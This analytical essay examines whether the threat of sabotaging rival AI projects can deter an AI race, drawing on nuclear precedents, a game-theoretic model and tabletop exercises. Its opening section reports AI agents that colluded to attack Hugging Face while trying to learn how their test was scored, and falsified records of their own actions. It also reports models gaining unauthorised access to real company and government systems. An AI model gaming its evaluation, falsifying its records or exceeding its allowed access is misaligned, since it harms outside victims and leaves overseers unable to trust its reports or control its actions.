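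OpenAI then invited outside investigators to examine the agents' behaviour, and the evaluator METR published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how an automated system was scoring their test. Some had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated. Such records could mislead a government trying to establish what had happened, even if the company handed them over honestly.

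Other incidents took longer to come to light. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents. The models were taking part in security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. One attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic missed another incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 records, and found it only in August, seven months after it happened.

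In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without permission in June. Gibson reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) that the company discovered the access in August and told the authorities in September through a general email address.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When their developer found out | When the public learned whose agents they were |
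|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mid-July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Australian government | June | August | September |
| Anthropic's earliest case | January | August | September |

None of these attacks was an attempt to sabotage a foreign AI project, and none led one government to retaliate against another. Australia is an American ally, and its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach of government websites by OpenAI's agents "obviously unacceptable" but said there had been no wider damage to the country's network (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

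A similar breach at a Chinese AI company would be much more dangerous. Chinese investigators might trace it to an American developer's computers and conclude that the American government was behind it. The government could truthfully deny knowing about the attack, but it would issue the same denial if it were lying. Even OpenAI would have denied responsibility in good faith during the weeks before it discovered what its agents had done in Australia.

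A government can also disguise sabotage as an accident. AI agents have now attacked outsiders without orders, so a government that sabotages a rival can claim that an experiment got out of hand. In August the state-run magazine Beijing Review, in *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), accepted that the attack on Hugging Face had happened "with no human direction". China lost nothing by believing this, because the victim wasn't Chinese, but a government that had just lost a training run might be less willing to believe it.

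A developer can mistake its own AI for a foreign hacker. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI's infrastructure was also compromised, which their investigation did not cover. A company that finds an intruder in its training systems may suspect China first, especially during a race, and a government that already expects sabotage may not wait for a full investigation before responding.

It is unclear how far such mistakes could escalate. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert worries that an AI system could start a war that neither country wants. News of the Australian breach came out while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. Mueller, writing a year earlier, was much less worried about accidental wars, because historical evidence strongly suggests that governments start wars deliberately. If that is right, a single stray attack would lead to war only if a president decided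 it was worth fighting over. But the president could make that decision while wrongly believing that the other side had attacked on purpose.

Talking could clear up some of these mistakes. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for the incident hotline with China shortly before the September summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement. The hotline would let Washington warn Beijing within minutes that an American company's agents had escaped. But American officials would have had nothing to report until OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, which took about a week in the attack on Hugging Face and considerably longer in the Australian case.

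## How much delay can sabotage cause?

A government that sabotages a rival's AI project delays it but risks retaliation. The length of the delay depends on what the attack destroys and what the project has left to work with.

### What survives an attack

Besides chips and buildings, an AI project has trained models, algorithms, code and people who know how it all works. Most attacks reach only one or two of these.

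| Attack | What the project loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a training run | Work done since the last clean copy | Chips, staff, algorithms, older copies of the model |
| Malware that damages hardware | Some of its equipment | Saved models, staff, algorithms, undamaged chips |
| Cutting off a site's electricity | Running time until the power returns | Nearly everything |
| Missile strike on a datacenter | The building, its chips and any data stored only there | Copies elsewhere, most staff, algorithms, other sites |
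| Killing leading researchers | Expertise | Models, code, hardware, other staff |
| Nuclear explosion high above the country | Electronics and power grids over a wide area | Staff, algorithms, copies in safe places |

Developers save copies of a model throughout training. If hackers corrupt the model, the developer can return to a copy from before the damage, so the loss depends mainly on how soon somebody notices. If hackers corrupt a 90-day training run on day 20 and the developer finds out on day 25, it loses five days plus the time it needs to fix the fault. If it finds out on day 80, every copy from the past 60 days is suspect. Abecassis, in the essay for MIRI, expects developers to notice well before training ends because they track a model's performance closely. A saboteur can do less damage to make it harder to notice, but then it may not matter much.

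Even a false claim of sabotage could cause delay. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious behaviour in an American model, or just say that it had. The developer would have to check. If it couldn't rule the claim out, the American government might hesitate to use the model for military work, and it would struggle to gain a decisive strategic advantage without doing so.

Missiles do more lasting damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it plausible that an attack would stop work at a particular datacenter almost instantly. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that the developer could move its training elsewhere and rebuild the site. Moving would require another datacenter with enough suitable chips. The United States has many, though their owners are already using them. The White House's plan in *AI 2027* to seize the datacenters of OpenBrain's competitors could also get OpenBrain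 working again after a missile strike.

The most destructive attack in the table is a nuclear explosion in the upper atmosphere, which sends out a pulse that wrecks electronics far below. Delaney reports that a few such explosions might set American AI back by years. So a state could probably cause a delay that long, but only by using nuclear weapons.

### When a delay is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that tries to monopolise AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it nears completion, which would be deterrence by denial. Abecassis replies that sabotage would probably only delay the project, and that a government hoping for lasting dominance won't give up just because it has to wait a little longer. To deter such a government, its rivals would have to threaten targets outside its AI project. This would be deterrence by punishment, which Abecassis considers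 much more likely to escalate.

He concedes that a cautious government might still hold back if it was almost certain to lose a huge investment. But he doubts that sabotage could make failure that certain.

In the long run, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect sabotage to slow progress but not stop it. Algorithms and chips will keep improving even if nobody dares to build a giant datacenter. Eventually a project could surpass today's best models with much less hardware, or with hardware spread across many small sites.

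In a race, however, a delay can keep a state from winning even if its project continues. Suppose the leader needs four more months to reach superintelligence and its rival needs six. The table shows what happens if sabotage delays one or both of them.

| Delay to leader | Delay to rival | Leader finishes | Rival finishes | First to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Month 4 | Month 6 | Leader |
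| 1 month | None | Month 5 | Month 6 | Leader |
| 3 months | None | Month 7 | Month 6 | Rival |
| 3 months | 3 months | Month 7 | Month 9 | Leader |

The rival finishes first only if the leader loses over two months more than the rival does. A rival that causes a one-month delay has risked retaliation and will still lose, but after a three-month delay the leader could recover completely and still come second. So even if Abecassis is right that sabotage only delays a project, the threat of it could still work as deterrence by denial.

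If the leader can respond with equally damaging sabotage, as in the last row, it keeps its two-month lead. The rival's threat is then much weaker, unless the rival's project is harder to damage or quicker to repair than the leader's.

How much the rival gains from a delay also depends on what it fears. If only the leader is delayed, by three months, the rival builds the first superintelligence in month 6, instead of the leader building it in month 4. That is a great relief to a government that fears domination. A government that fears losing control of AI has gained only two months, and it can use them only if it doesn't race to finish its own project.

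States can also sabotage each other continuously, as they do in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. If sabotage slows the leader by a fraction *s*, the leader needs 4 / (1 − *s*) months, so the rival has to slow it by more than a third to win. In Dean's forecast for December 2027, China slows the American project by only 5 percent, while the United States slows the Chinese one by 40 percent. With those figures, the leader would finish in about 4.2 months and its rival in 10, which would widen the gap from two months to almost six.

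Real leads may be longer than two months. Amodei's figure is 6 to 12 months, and the six-month delay in Delaney's estimate would erase all of a six-month lead or half of a 12-month lead.

### Why a month matters more once AI speeds up research

A one-month halt delays the leader's finish by one month, however fast its researchers work. Their speed does affect how much of its lead the halt removes.

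An "ordinary month" is the progress that researchers make in a month without AI's help. The leader has 40 ordinary months of work left and its rival has 60, so the leader is 20 ahead. If AI makes both projects ten times faster, they need four and six months, as in the example above. If sabotage then stops the leader for a month, its rival makes ten ordinary months of progress and closes half the gap. Without AI's help, the rival would have closed only a twentieth of it. A short outage during a recursion can therefore matter as much as a very long one before it.

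A rival benefits fully from a halt only if its own research is also fast. With the speedups in Dean's forecast for August 2027, OpenBrain would lose 25 months of progress, at the pace of research without AI, if it halted for one month. DeepCent would gain only ten of those months on it, or one month if DeepCent had no help from AI.

AI should also make some repairs faster. Thousands of AI systems could search for corrupted data or rewrite damaged code, but they can't make the concrete in a rebuilt facility set sooner. During a recursion, hacking may therefore cause shorter delays than before, while missile strikes cause delays about as long as ever. This would give a desperate rival a reason to escalate from hacking to physical attacks.

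### What sabotage did to nuclear programmes

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes for decades, and experts still disagree about how much delay the attacks caused. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Defenders of the raid note that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme until the raid prompted Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. The new programme had to take a slower technical route, but within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of a weapon. By a widely cited count, the programme's staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. It ended only because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors.

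Stuxnet did limited damage to Iran's centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of them. Abecassis estimates that it destroyed 11 percent of those it could have reached. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back 18 months to two years, but other experts were sceptical. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka found that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the attacks.

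In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites, and Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at a few months, but the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. His inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and in the following months they couldn't get into the bombed enrichment sites.

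The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, only eight months after the first attacks. They evidently didn't think the first attacks had been enough. The new war also makes it impossible to measure how long Iran would have needed to recover from them.

These cases support Abecassis's view that sabotage delays a determined state without stopping it. But a nuclear programme takes many years, so a delay of one or two years may be only a small part of that time. In the AI race, the same delay would be longer than the leader's lead. Iraq responded by spending ten years on a bigger and more secret programme, but the leader in AI would have little time to do the same.

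### Datacenters in the 2026 war with Iran

Iran responded to the February attacks partly by striking datacenters belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and that another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged its infrastructure. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

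AWS immediately warned that recovery would be slow. Three weeks later, drones reportedly disrupted its Bahrain region again (W.Media, *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*, 2026). At the end of April, 37 services in the UAE were still down, and AWS expected repairs to take several more months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026).

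Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that AWS said in September it couldn't restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. AWS is replacing the equipment but has given no date for restoring full service.

Six months without recovery is a long time for a company that plans to invest $220 billion this year. But it doesn't show how much delay a few drones can cause on their own. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* says that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months after the drones did, and that Iranian state media claimed the site had been destroyed. Repeated attacks slow repairs, and a state trying to hold back a rival's AI project might also attack repeatedly.

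The customers recovered much faster than the buildings. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that most of them had resumed work in other parts of the world, using backups or data they could still copy. Customers who kept their only copy in the damaged data centers lost it. AWS divides each region into "availability zones" so that one accident can't disable them all, but according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the damage in Bahrain spread across several zones and exceeded what the system could withstand.

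An AI developer could also protect its models by keeping copies far apart, but finding somewhere to run them would be harder. Most AWS customers need a tiny share of the company's computers, whereas a leading AI developer might need hundreds of thousands of the best chips at once. Justin Copie, whose company works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. A developer that lost its main datacenter would probably have to take over chips other companies were using, perhaps with the government's help.

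### Replacing chips and power equipment

If no spare datacenter is available, the project has to wait for new equipment. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to manufacture, not counting packaging and testing, and manufacturers have usually sold their output in advance. A government could move its own project to the front of the queue if the factories were still working and not blockaded.

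Electrical equipment may take longer to replace than chips. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in 2025 that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks, or almost two and a half years, for a large power transformer. Emergency purchases and equipment from other sites could shorten the wait, but an attacker might still cause a longer delay by destroying a substation than by destroying some of the chips it powers.

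Trade restrictions can cause comparable delays without damaging anything. Since November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in overseas datacenters that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this computing power entirely.

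That would add about six months to each release, which is the delay Delaney requires for sabotage to count as successful, and the effect would last as long as the restrictions. Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful, and it may find other chips. But if the estimate is roughly right, the United States can slow a Chinese developer considerably without hacking or bombing anyone. China has no equally easy way to slow American developers because, apart from Taiwan, they depend much less on chips in countries that China can influence.

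### What hardening costs

A leader can shorten its recovery time by hardening its project against sabotage, but hardening takes time too. If a leader with a two-month lead spends three months on protection, it falls a month behind its rival even without an attack. If it spends one month, and this cuts the delay from an attack from three months to two weeks, it finishes in month 5.5, half a month ahead of its rival.

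Burying datacenters is far too slow for a project that is already close to its goal. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground datacenter takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. The largest sites now take just under two years, so an underground equivalent might take six to ten. A state that wanted to race for superintelligence underground would have to start building long before it knew that it needed the protection. The datacenter would also be more expensive, and it would still be vulnerable through its electricity supply and the systems that remove its heat.

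Dispersal is quicker because a developer can use datacenters that already exist. If a rival has enough missiles to destroy three sites, a leader that has spread its chips evenly over four sites would keep 25 percent of its computing power, while one that has spread them over 20 would keep 85 percent. If progress were proportional to computing power, four months of work would then take 16 months with the four-site layout and 4.7 months with the 20-site layout.

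Those figures leave out how much dispersal itself can slow training, since chips at distant sites have to exchange large amounts of data. An intelligence recursion may be easier to disperse than a single training run, because thousands of copies of a finished model can work on separate experiments with much less communication. But the copies would still need to train the next model somewhere.

The UAE had planned to build a 5-gigawatt AI datacenter complex, among the largest outside the United States, on one campus. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the war prompted it to reconsider. Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) describes the replacement as a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of a single ten-square-mile campus. Warner's *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (2026) reports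 that the country is moving infrastructure underground and may do the same with the AI project.

This lends some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that the threat of attack slows a project by forcing its owner to spend time and money on protection. It also shows that a state may respond to attacks by making its datacenters harder to destroy, which MAIM's supporters want states to avoid.

Better computer security could be dangerous if it left rivals with no way to stop a leading AI project except missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such a project to use many AI systems to find and fix its own weaknesses, perhaps until even the best state hackers can do little to it.

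### How capable attackers are now

AI has improved attack as well as defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated computer networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the institute's most difficult network in every completed run, without human help, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The testers had hardened the network and hadn't deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

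The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. A leading AI developer would have staff watching for intruders, and its own models could help them.

Breaking into a network also doesn't guarantee a long delay. The attackers would have to damage something the developer couldn't restore from a backup, or stay hidden long enough to spoil weeks of work. Past cyberattacks rarely had lasting effects, as Sulmeyer observes, but a state with models this good could attack a project and its suppliers thousands of times. It might succeed often enough to slow the project, even if each successful attack delayed it by only a few days.

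## Both pictures in one model, and what tabletop exercises found

Better hacking tools may make sabotage more effective, but they don't guarantee that the threat of it will work. A leader that expects to hide its project has little to fear from a rival's best weapons, and a rival that can see the whole project may still do nothing because it fears retaliation. The small model below combines visibility, retaliation and recovery time in two formulas. Its numbers are only illustrative, so it can't estimate the chance of a war, but it can help work out which conditions must hold together before a threat restrains anyone.

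### How the model works

A leading state chooses between racing for superintelligence and holding back. Its rival watches as well as it can and chooses whether to attack. Four probabilities matter:

- *v* is the chance that the rival detects a race in time to attack.
- *k* is the chance that an attack succeeds, meaning that it delays the project by more than the leader's lead.
- *p* is how likely the rival thinks it is, when it makes its decision, that a race is really under way.
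- *a* is the chance that the leader traces an attack and retaliates.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to the leader, and that any attack costs it 20 in damage and disruption, even if the project survives. If the rival attacks every race it detects, racing is worth on average

100(1 − vk) − 20v.

Here vk is the chance that the rival both detects the race and stops it. Holding back is worth 40, because the leader gives up the prize but keeps its independence and a profitable AI industry.

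The rival avoids a loss of 100 if it stops a real race, and it loses 40 if the leader retaliates. It attacks if

100pk > 40a.

The threat deters the leader only if racing pays less than 40 and the leader believes that the rival would really attack.

### Four cases

| Case | v | k | p | a | Racing pays | Rival's gain against its cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 81 against 36 | The leader holds back |
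| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 75 | 15 against 12 | The leader races and the rival attacks |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 100 | 15 against 36 | The leader races unopposed |
| 4, before hardening | – | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | – | 45 against 36 | The rival attacks now |
| 4, after hardening | – | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | – | 15 against 36 | The rival never attacks |

Case 1 is the world that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. The rival can monitor the leader's project closely and damage it severely, so racing is nearly worthless. The leader would almost certainly retaliate, but this doesn't weaken the threat of sabotage, because the rival fears the leader's superintelligence more than retaliation.

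Case 2 is closer to *AI 2027*. Sabotage usually fails, so the leader races. It is also hard to trace, so the rival tries it anyway. If the rival's beliefs are accurate, out of every 100 such attacks, 15 stop a race, 35 fail to stop one, and 50 hit a project that wasn't racing. The rival therefore angers the leader and gains nothing in 85 of the 100 attacks.

Case 3 differs only in that the leader is much better at tracing attacks. This deters the rival from attacking, so the leader races without fear of sabotage. Somebody who mainly fears war should prefer this to case 2, but somebody who mainly fears the superintelligence might not. The rival's restraint could also end for reasons unrelated to AI. Delaney observes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. In such a war, the rival would already be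 suffering most of the retaliation it would otherwise risk.

In case 4, the rival has an ambiguous alarm and good weapons, but the leader is about to harden its project. Attacking now is barely worthwhile. Once the hardening is complete, even a rival certain of a race wouldn't attack, because 100 × 1 × 0.3 is only 30.

Without the hardening, the rival would do better to wait if its spies could learn the truth in time. Half the time they would find a race, and an attack would then be worth 90 − 36, or 54. The other half of the time, the rival would leave the project alone. Waiting would therefore be worth 27 on average, compared with 9 for attacking at once. The hardening removes the option of waiting, so the rival attacks even though the chance of a race is only 50%.

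A leader can create the same pressure without hardening anything. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr points out that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could block its rival's strike. If so, *k* collapses at the end of every race, and the rival's last good chance to attack comes shortly before the leader reaches superintelligence.

The rival can deter the leader only if it can both detect races and attack them successfully. If its attacks succeed 90 percent of the time, the leader holds back only if the rival detects more than about 55 percent of races. If the rival detects every race, its attacks must succeed more than 40 percent of the time. If it detects only half of them, even attacks that always succeed only lower the value of racing to 40, the same as the value of holding back.

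The rival's own condition is much easier to meet. In case 2 it attacks whenever *pk* is above 0.12. So an attack can be worth trying at a *pk* well below the level at which the threat of one deters anybody, and most of the danger of escalation lies between those two thresholds.

Delaney's credences can replace some of the invented figures. If a six-month delay is enough to erase the lead, his 60 percent credence in a damaging Chinese attack can serve as *vk*. The expected payoff from racing is then between 20 and 28, depending on how often China attacks, so the United States would hold back. But the 60 percent applies only if China fears disempowerment, which Delaney considers 70 percent likely. If China doesn't fear it, the race is unopposed and the payoff is 100. Averaging over both cases gives racing an expected payoff between 44 and 50, slightly more than restraint. On these numbers,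 the threat deters the United States if it knows that China fears disempowerment, but not if it has only the 70 percent estimate to go on.

### When holding back doesn't protect the leader

Let *f* be the chance that the rival mistakenly attacks a leader that isn't racing, and suppose that such an attack lowers the leader's payoff by 50. The leader's expected payoff from holding back is then 40 − 50*f*. In case 1, where the payoff from racing is 1, racing becomes the better choice once *f* exceeds 0.78.

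That leaves a lot of room for error, but only because a race in case 1 is nearly hopeless. If the rival detects 80 percent of races instead of 90, racing yields 12 and the limit on *f* falls to 0.56. If it detects 60 percent, racing yields 34 and the limit is 0.12. A rival with mediocre spies must therefore keep false alarms very rare.

In case 1, false alarms change the leader's decision before they change the rival's, even though they also make each alarm less reliable. Suppose the rival thinks a race is as likely as not before any alarm. With *f* at 0.78, an alarm is right about 54 percent of the time, and attacking is still worthwhile (48 against 36), so the rival would keep attacking after its attacks had stopped deterring the leader.

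A leader may also cause a false alarm while trying to prevent one. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door simulation of a crisis between the two countries. The American team meant its moves as signs of restraint, but the Chinese team took them for preparations to fight. This was a single simulation of a military crisis, with no superintelligence involved. But a secret AI training programme may be even easier to misread, because the company running it, unlike the American team, isn't trying to be understood.

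### Does stopping cost as much as an attack?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that halting harms a state as much as an attack would. The figures above help show how much depends on whether they are right.

In the model, a successful attack leaves the leader with −20, because it wins nothing and has to repair the damage. If halting were equally bad, racing would never be the worse choice, because its value falls to −20 only if the rival is certain to detect the race and certain to stop it. In case 1, the leader would race because it has a 19 percent chance of getting through. So if halting really is as bad as being sabotaged, the conclusion follows, and no realistic threat of sabotage would deter anyone.

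The premise doesn't have to be very wrong for deterrence to work, though. In case 1, holding back only has to be worth more than 1, which is less than a fifth of the way up a scale from −20 for a successful attack to 100 for victory. In case 2, it would have to be worth more than 75, about four-fifths of the way up. The objection is therefore strongest where sabotage is unreliable, and much weaker where a race would almost certainly fail.

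Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals should tie their threats to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion. The leader would then have to give up only that method and could keep improving its AI with people in charge of the research.

This makes it easier for the leader to give in, but harder for the rival to check that it has. The rival can easily tell a leader that has shut down its datacenters from one that is racing, but a leader that continues with milder methods looks much like one that has crossed the line, so *v* is likely to fall and *f* to rise.

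The value of holding back also depends on whether the rival does the same, and the figure of 40 assumes that it does. If the leader stopped and its rival built a superintelligence, the leader would suffer the defeat that the rival now fears, and halting might well be worse than an attack. Delaney thinks that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for American ones. A government frightened enough of superintelligence to attack a nuclear power has reason to want nobody to build it, and if it raced ahead while sabotaging the Americans, they would probably escalate.

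Delaney adds that the American public doesn't much care about gaining a decisive strategic advantage but would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. An elected government might therefore value a future in which both countries remain great powers quite highly. Abecassis, in the essay for MIRI, is less hopeful. He thinks neither country is likely to accept even the possibility of being inferior. China intends to match or surpass the United States in every field, and Americans may want to use AI to defend Western values against a rising China. He also suspects that governments may let private companies race ahead because they fear that any interference would spoil their chance of winning.

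Much of this argument is therefore about whether a government could tolerate parity, and has little to do with sabotage. People who think it could will expect moderate threats to work, while those who think it couldn't will expect even strong threats to fail.

### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is the danger of the AI itself. It treats winning as worth 100 to the leader, as if there were no risk of losing control. If a completed race instead had a 30 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −100, winning would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100, or 40, which is no better than holding back even if nobody interferes. A leader that takes this risk seriously therefore needs very little deterring. In case 2, where sabotage is weak, racing would be worth only 24, and the leader would now hold back.

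RAND's report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* centres on a mathematical model of this trade-off. Each state decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived advantage of being first against the perceived risks. These include an uncontrolled AI, amateurs using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and instability that leads to a war between great powers.

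The two states in the model also never negotiate. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies a theory James Fearon published in 1995. War destroys things both sides want, so two rational states should prefer a deal that roughly reflects their strength. Fearon gives two main reasons why they may fight anyway. They may have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Delaney thinks both problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence, and that the commitment problem is more serious.

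Case 4 shows why. The attack is worth only 9 to the rival, but a leader that wasn't racing would lose 50. The leader could offer the rival a concession worth 10, such as access for inspectors, and both would be better off. But once the project was hardened, the leader could expel the inspectors and the rival could no longer do much about it. A rival that expects this will refuse the offer. An agreement to postpone the hardening would be more convincing, because the rival would still be able to enforce it.

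Private information can make an otherwise effective threat fail. Suppose the rival detects 90 percent of races and its attacks succeed 90 percent of the time, but the leader thinks they succeed only 30 percent of the time. The leader then expects a payoff of 55 from racing, when the true expected payoff is 1. It races and the rival attacks, though neither would have happened if the leader had known how capable its rival was.

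The model also treats *p*, the rival's prior estimate of the chance of a race, as fixed, although a rival that trusted deterrence completely would have a low *p*. If everyone believed that no leader would dare to race, the rival would dismiss every alarm as false, and a leader could then race safely. With a detection rate of 90 percent, a false alarm rate of 10 percent, and the weapons and retaliation of case 1, the rival stops acting on alarms once *p* falls below about 7 percent. A threat like this works only while the rival keeps some suspicion, so inspections that reduced suspicion too far would have to deter a race without it.

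The model also simplifies retaliation by always setting the rival's loss from it at 40, when the rival could lose far more by bombing a nuclear power's datacenters. Even in case 1, the rival would no longer attack if it would lose more than 90 from retaliation, slightly less than it expects to lose if the leader wins. A threat of missile strikes that could start a nuclear war is credible only if the rival thinks losing the race would be about as bad as such a war. It is much easier to make a threat of hacking credible.

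Finally, only one state races in the model and only one attacks, whereas the United States and China can each do both. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root gives each country both roles. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. They would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which come with an AI breakthrough), repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition less stable.

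The result for repeated play is a little surprising. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier, because a player who cheats can expect to be punished in later rounds. A race that somebody can win outright may be an exception, because the winner needn't worry about the next round.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also uses game theory but reaches the opposite conclusion, that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. The model above can produce either result, depending on the values assigned to winning and holding back. Game theory can show what follows from a government's fears and ambitions, but finding out what those are takes other evidence.

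### RAND's "Day After" exercises

One way to find out is to hold tabletop exercises and see what the players decide. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, business leaders, academics and foreign partners. Two reports from October 2025 describe ten of them.

Each exercise is designed to last two hours and require no preparation. The organisers choose 10 to 16 players for their careers and experience. Usually the players act as the senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator acts as the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis, then they discuss options prepared by their "staffs" and recommend a course of action to the president. They then play a second turn with new information.

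*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already reached that goal and asks for the government's support.

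Players' recommendations depended largely on whether they thought the first country to build such an AI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought so gave more serious consideration to options that might help American AI but undermine stability between the United States and China. They also wanted to act faster than the government's normal procedures allow. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

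In the first turn, the United States is in the same position as the model's rival. It has an alarm but doesn't know whether China's plan is realistic, and the players spent much of their time on that question. In the model, a strong belief in first-mover advantage would raise the rival's potential loss above 100. In case 3, the rival holds back because the attack would probably fail and the leader would probably retaliate, but it would attack anyway if it thought it stood to lose more than 240. The 12-month deadline also gives the exercise some of the urgency of case 4.

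But countering China's progress can mean export controls as easily as sabotage, and many players simply wanted more investment and looser energy regulation at home. The exercise is better evidence about what makes American officials feel desperate than about what they would then do. Nobody played China, so it can't show whether an American threat would have stopped the Chinese programme.

The other report, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), shares the main title *Infinite Potential* and covers four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack hits the United States, and the government can't work out who is behind it. About a week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading through the world's computer networks.

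While the source was unknown, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They also thought the government needed much better ways to analyse AI models quickly, probably with help from the companies, as well as tougher infrastructure and a plan written before the crisis.

This exercise is evidence about *a*, the chance that a victim traces an attack and responds to it, which is the only difference between cases 2 and 3. It suggests that a government unsure who attacked it struggles to settle on any response, so *a* would be low for a well-hidden attack, as in case 2. However, the target in the exercise was a whole country, and a spoiled training run would put much less pressure on a president to respond. The scenario looks more plausible now, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face nine months after the report came out.

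### Exercises with a rival at the table

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game about AI development in which other players make the rival's decisions. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it typically has four teams, representing technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. By 2024 its facilitators had run 43 games over about four years, far more than the number of times either RAND scenario was run.

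The companies generally end up racing each other, and they stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a "radically transformative" AI. The game's developers say that this concern has grown. Players also disrupt the supply of chips, which slows AI without stopping it and makes relations between the teams less stable.

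The military attacks look most like case 4, where a trailing state acts before it loses the ability to. They also mean that any threats those trailing governments made didn't deter the leader in time. But it's unclear how often "sometimes" is, because the findings come mostly from the facilitators' impressions of what tended to happen. They also include no figure for how often the leader backed down, the figure a supporter of MAIM would most like to see.

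Abecassis describes other exercises, Superintelligence Rising and those behind *AI 2027*, in which American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. The sabotage slowed both projects but stopped neither, and he calls this situation stable. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He calls his sample limited and doesn't say how many games it includes.

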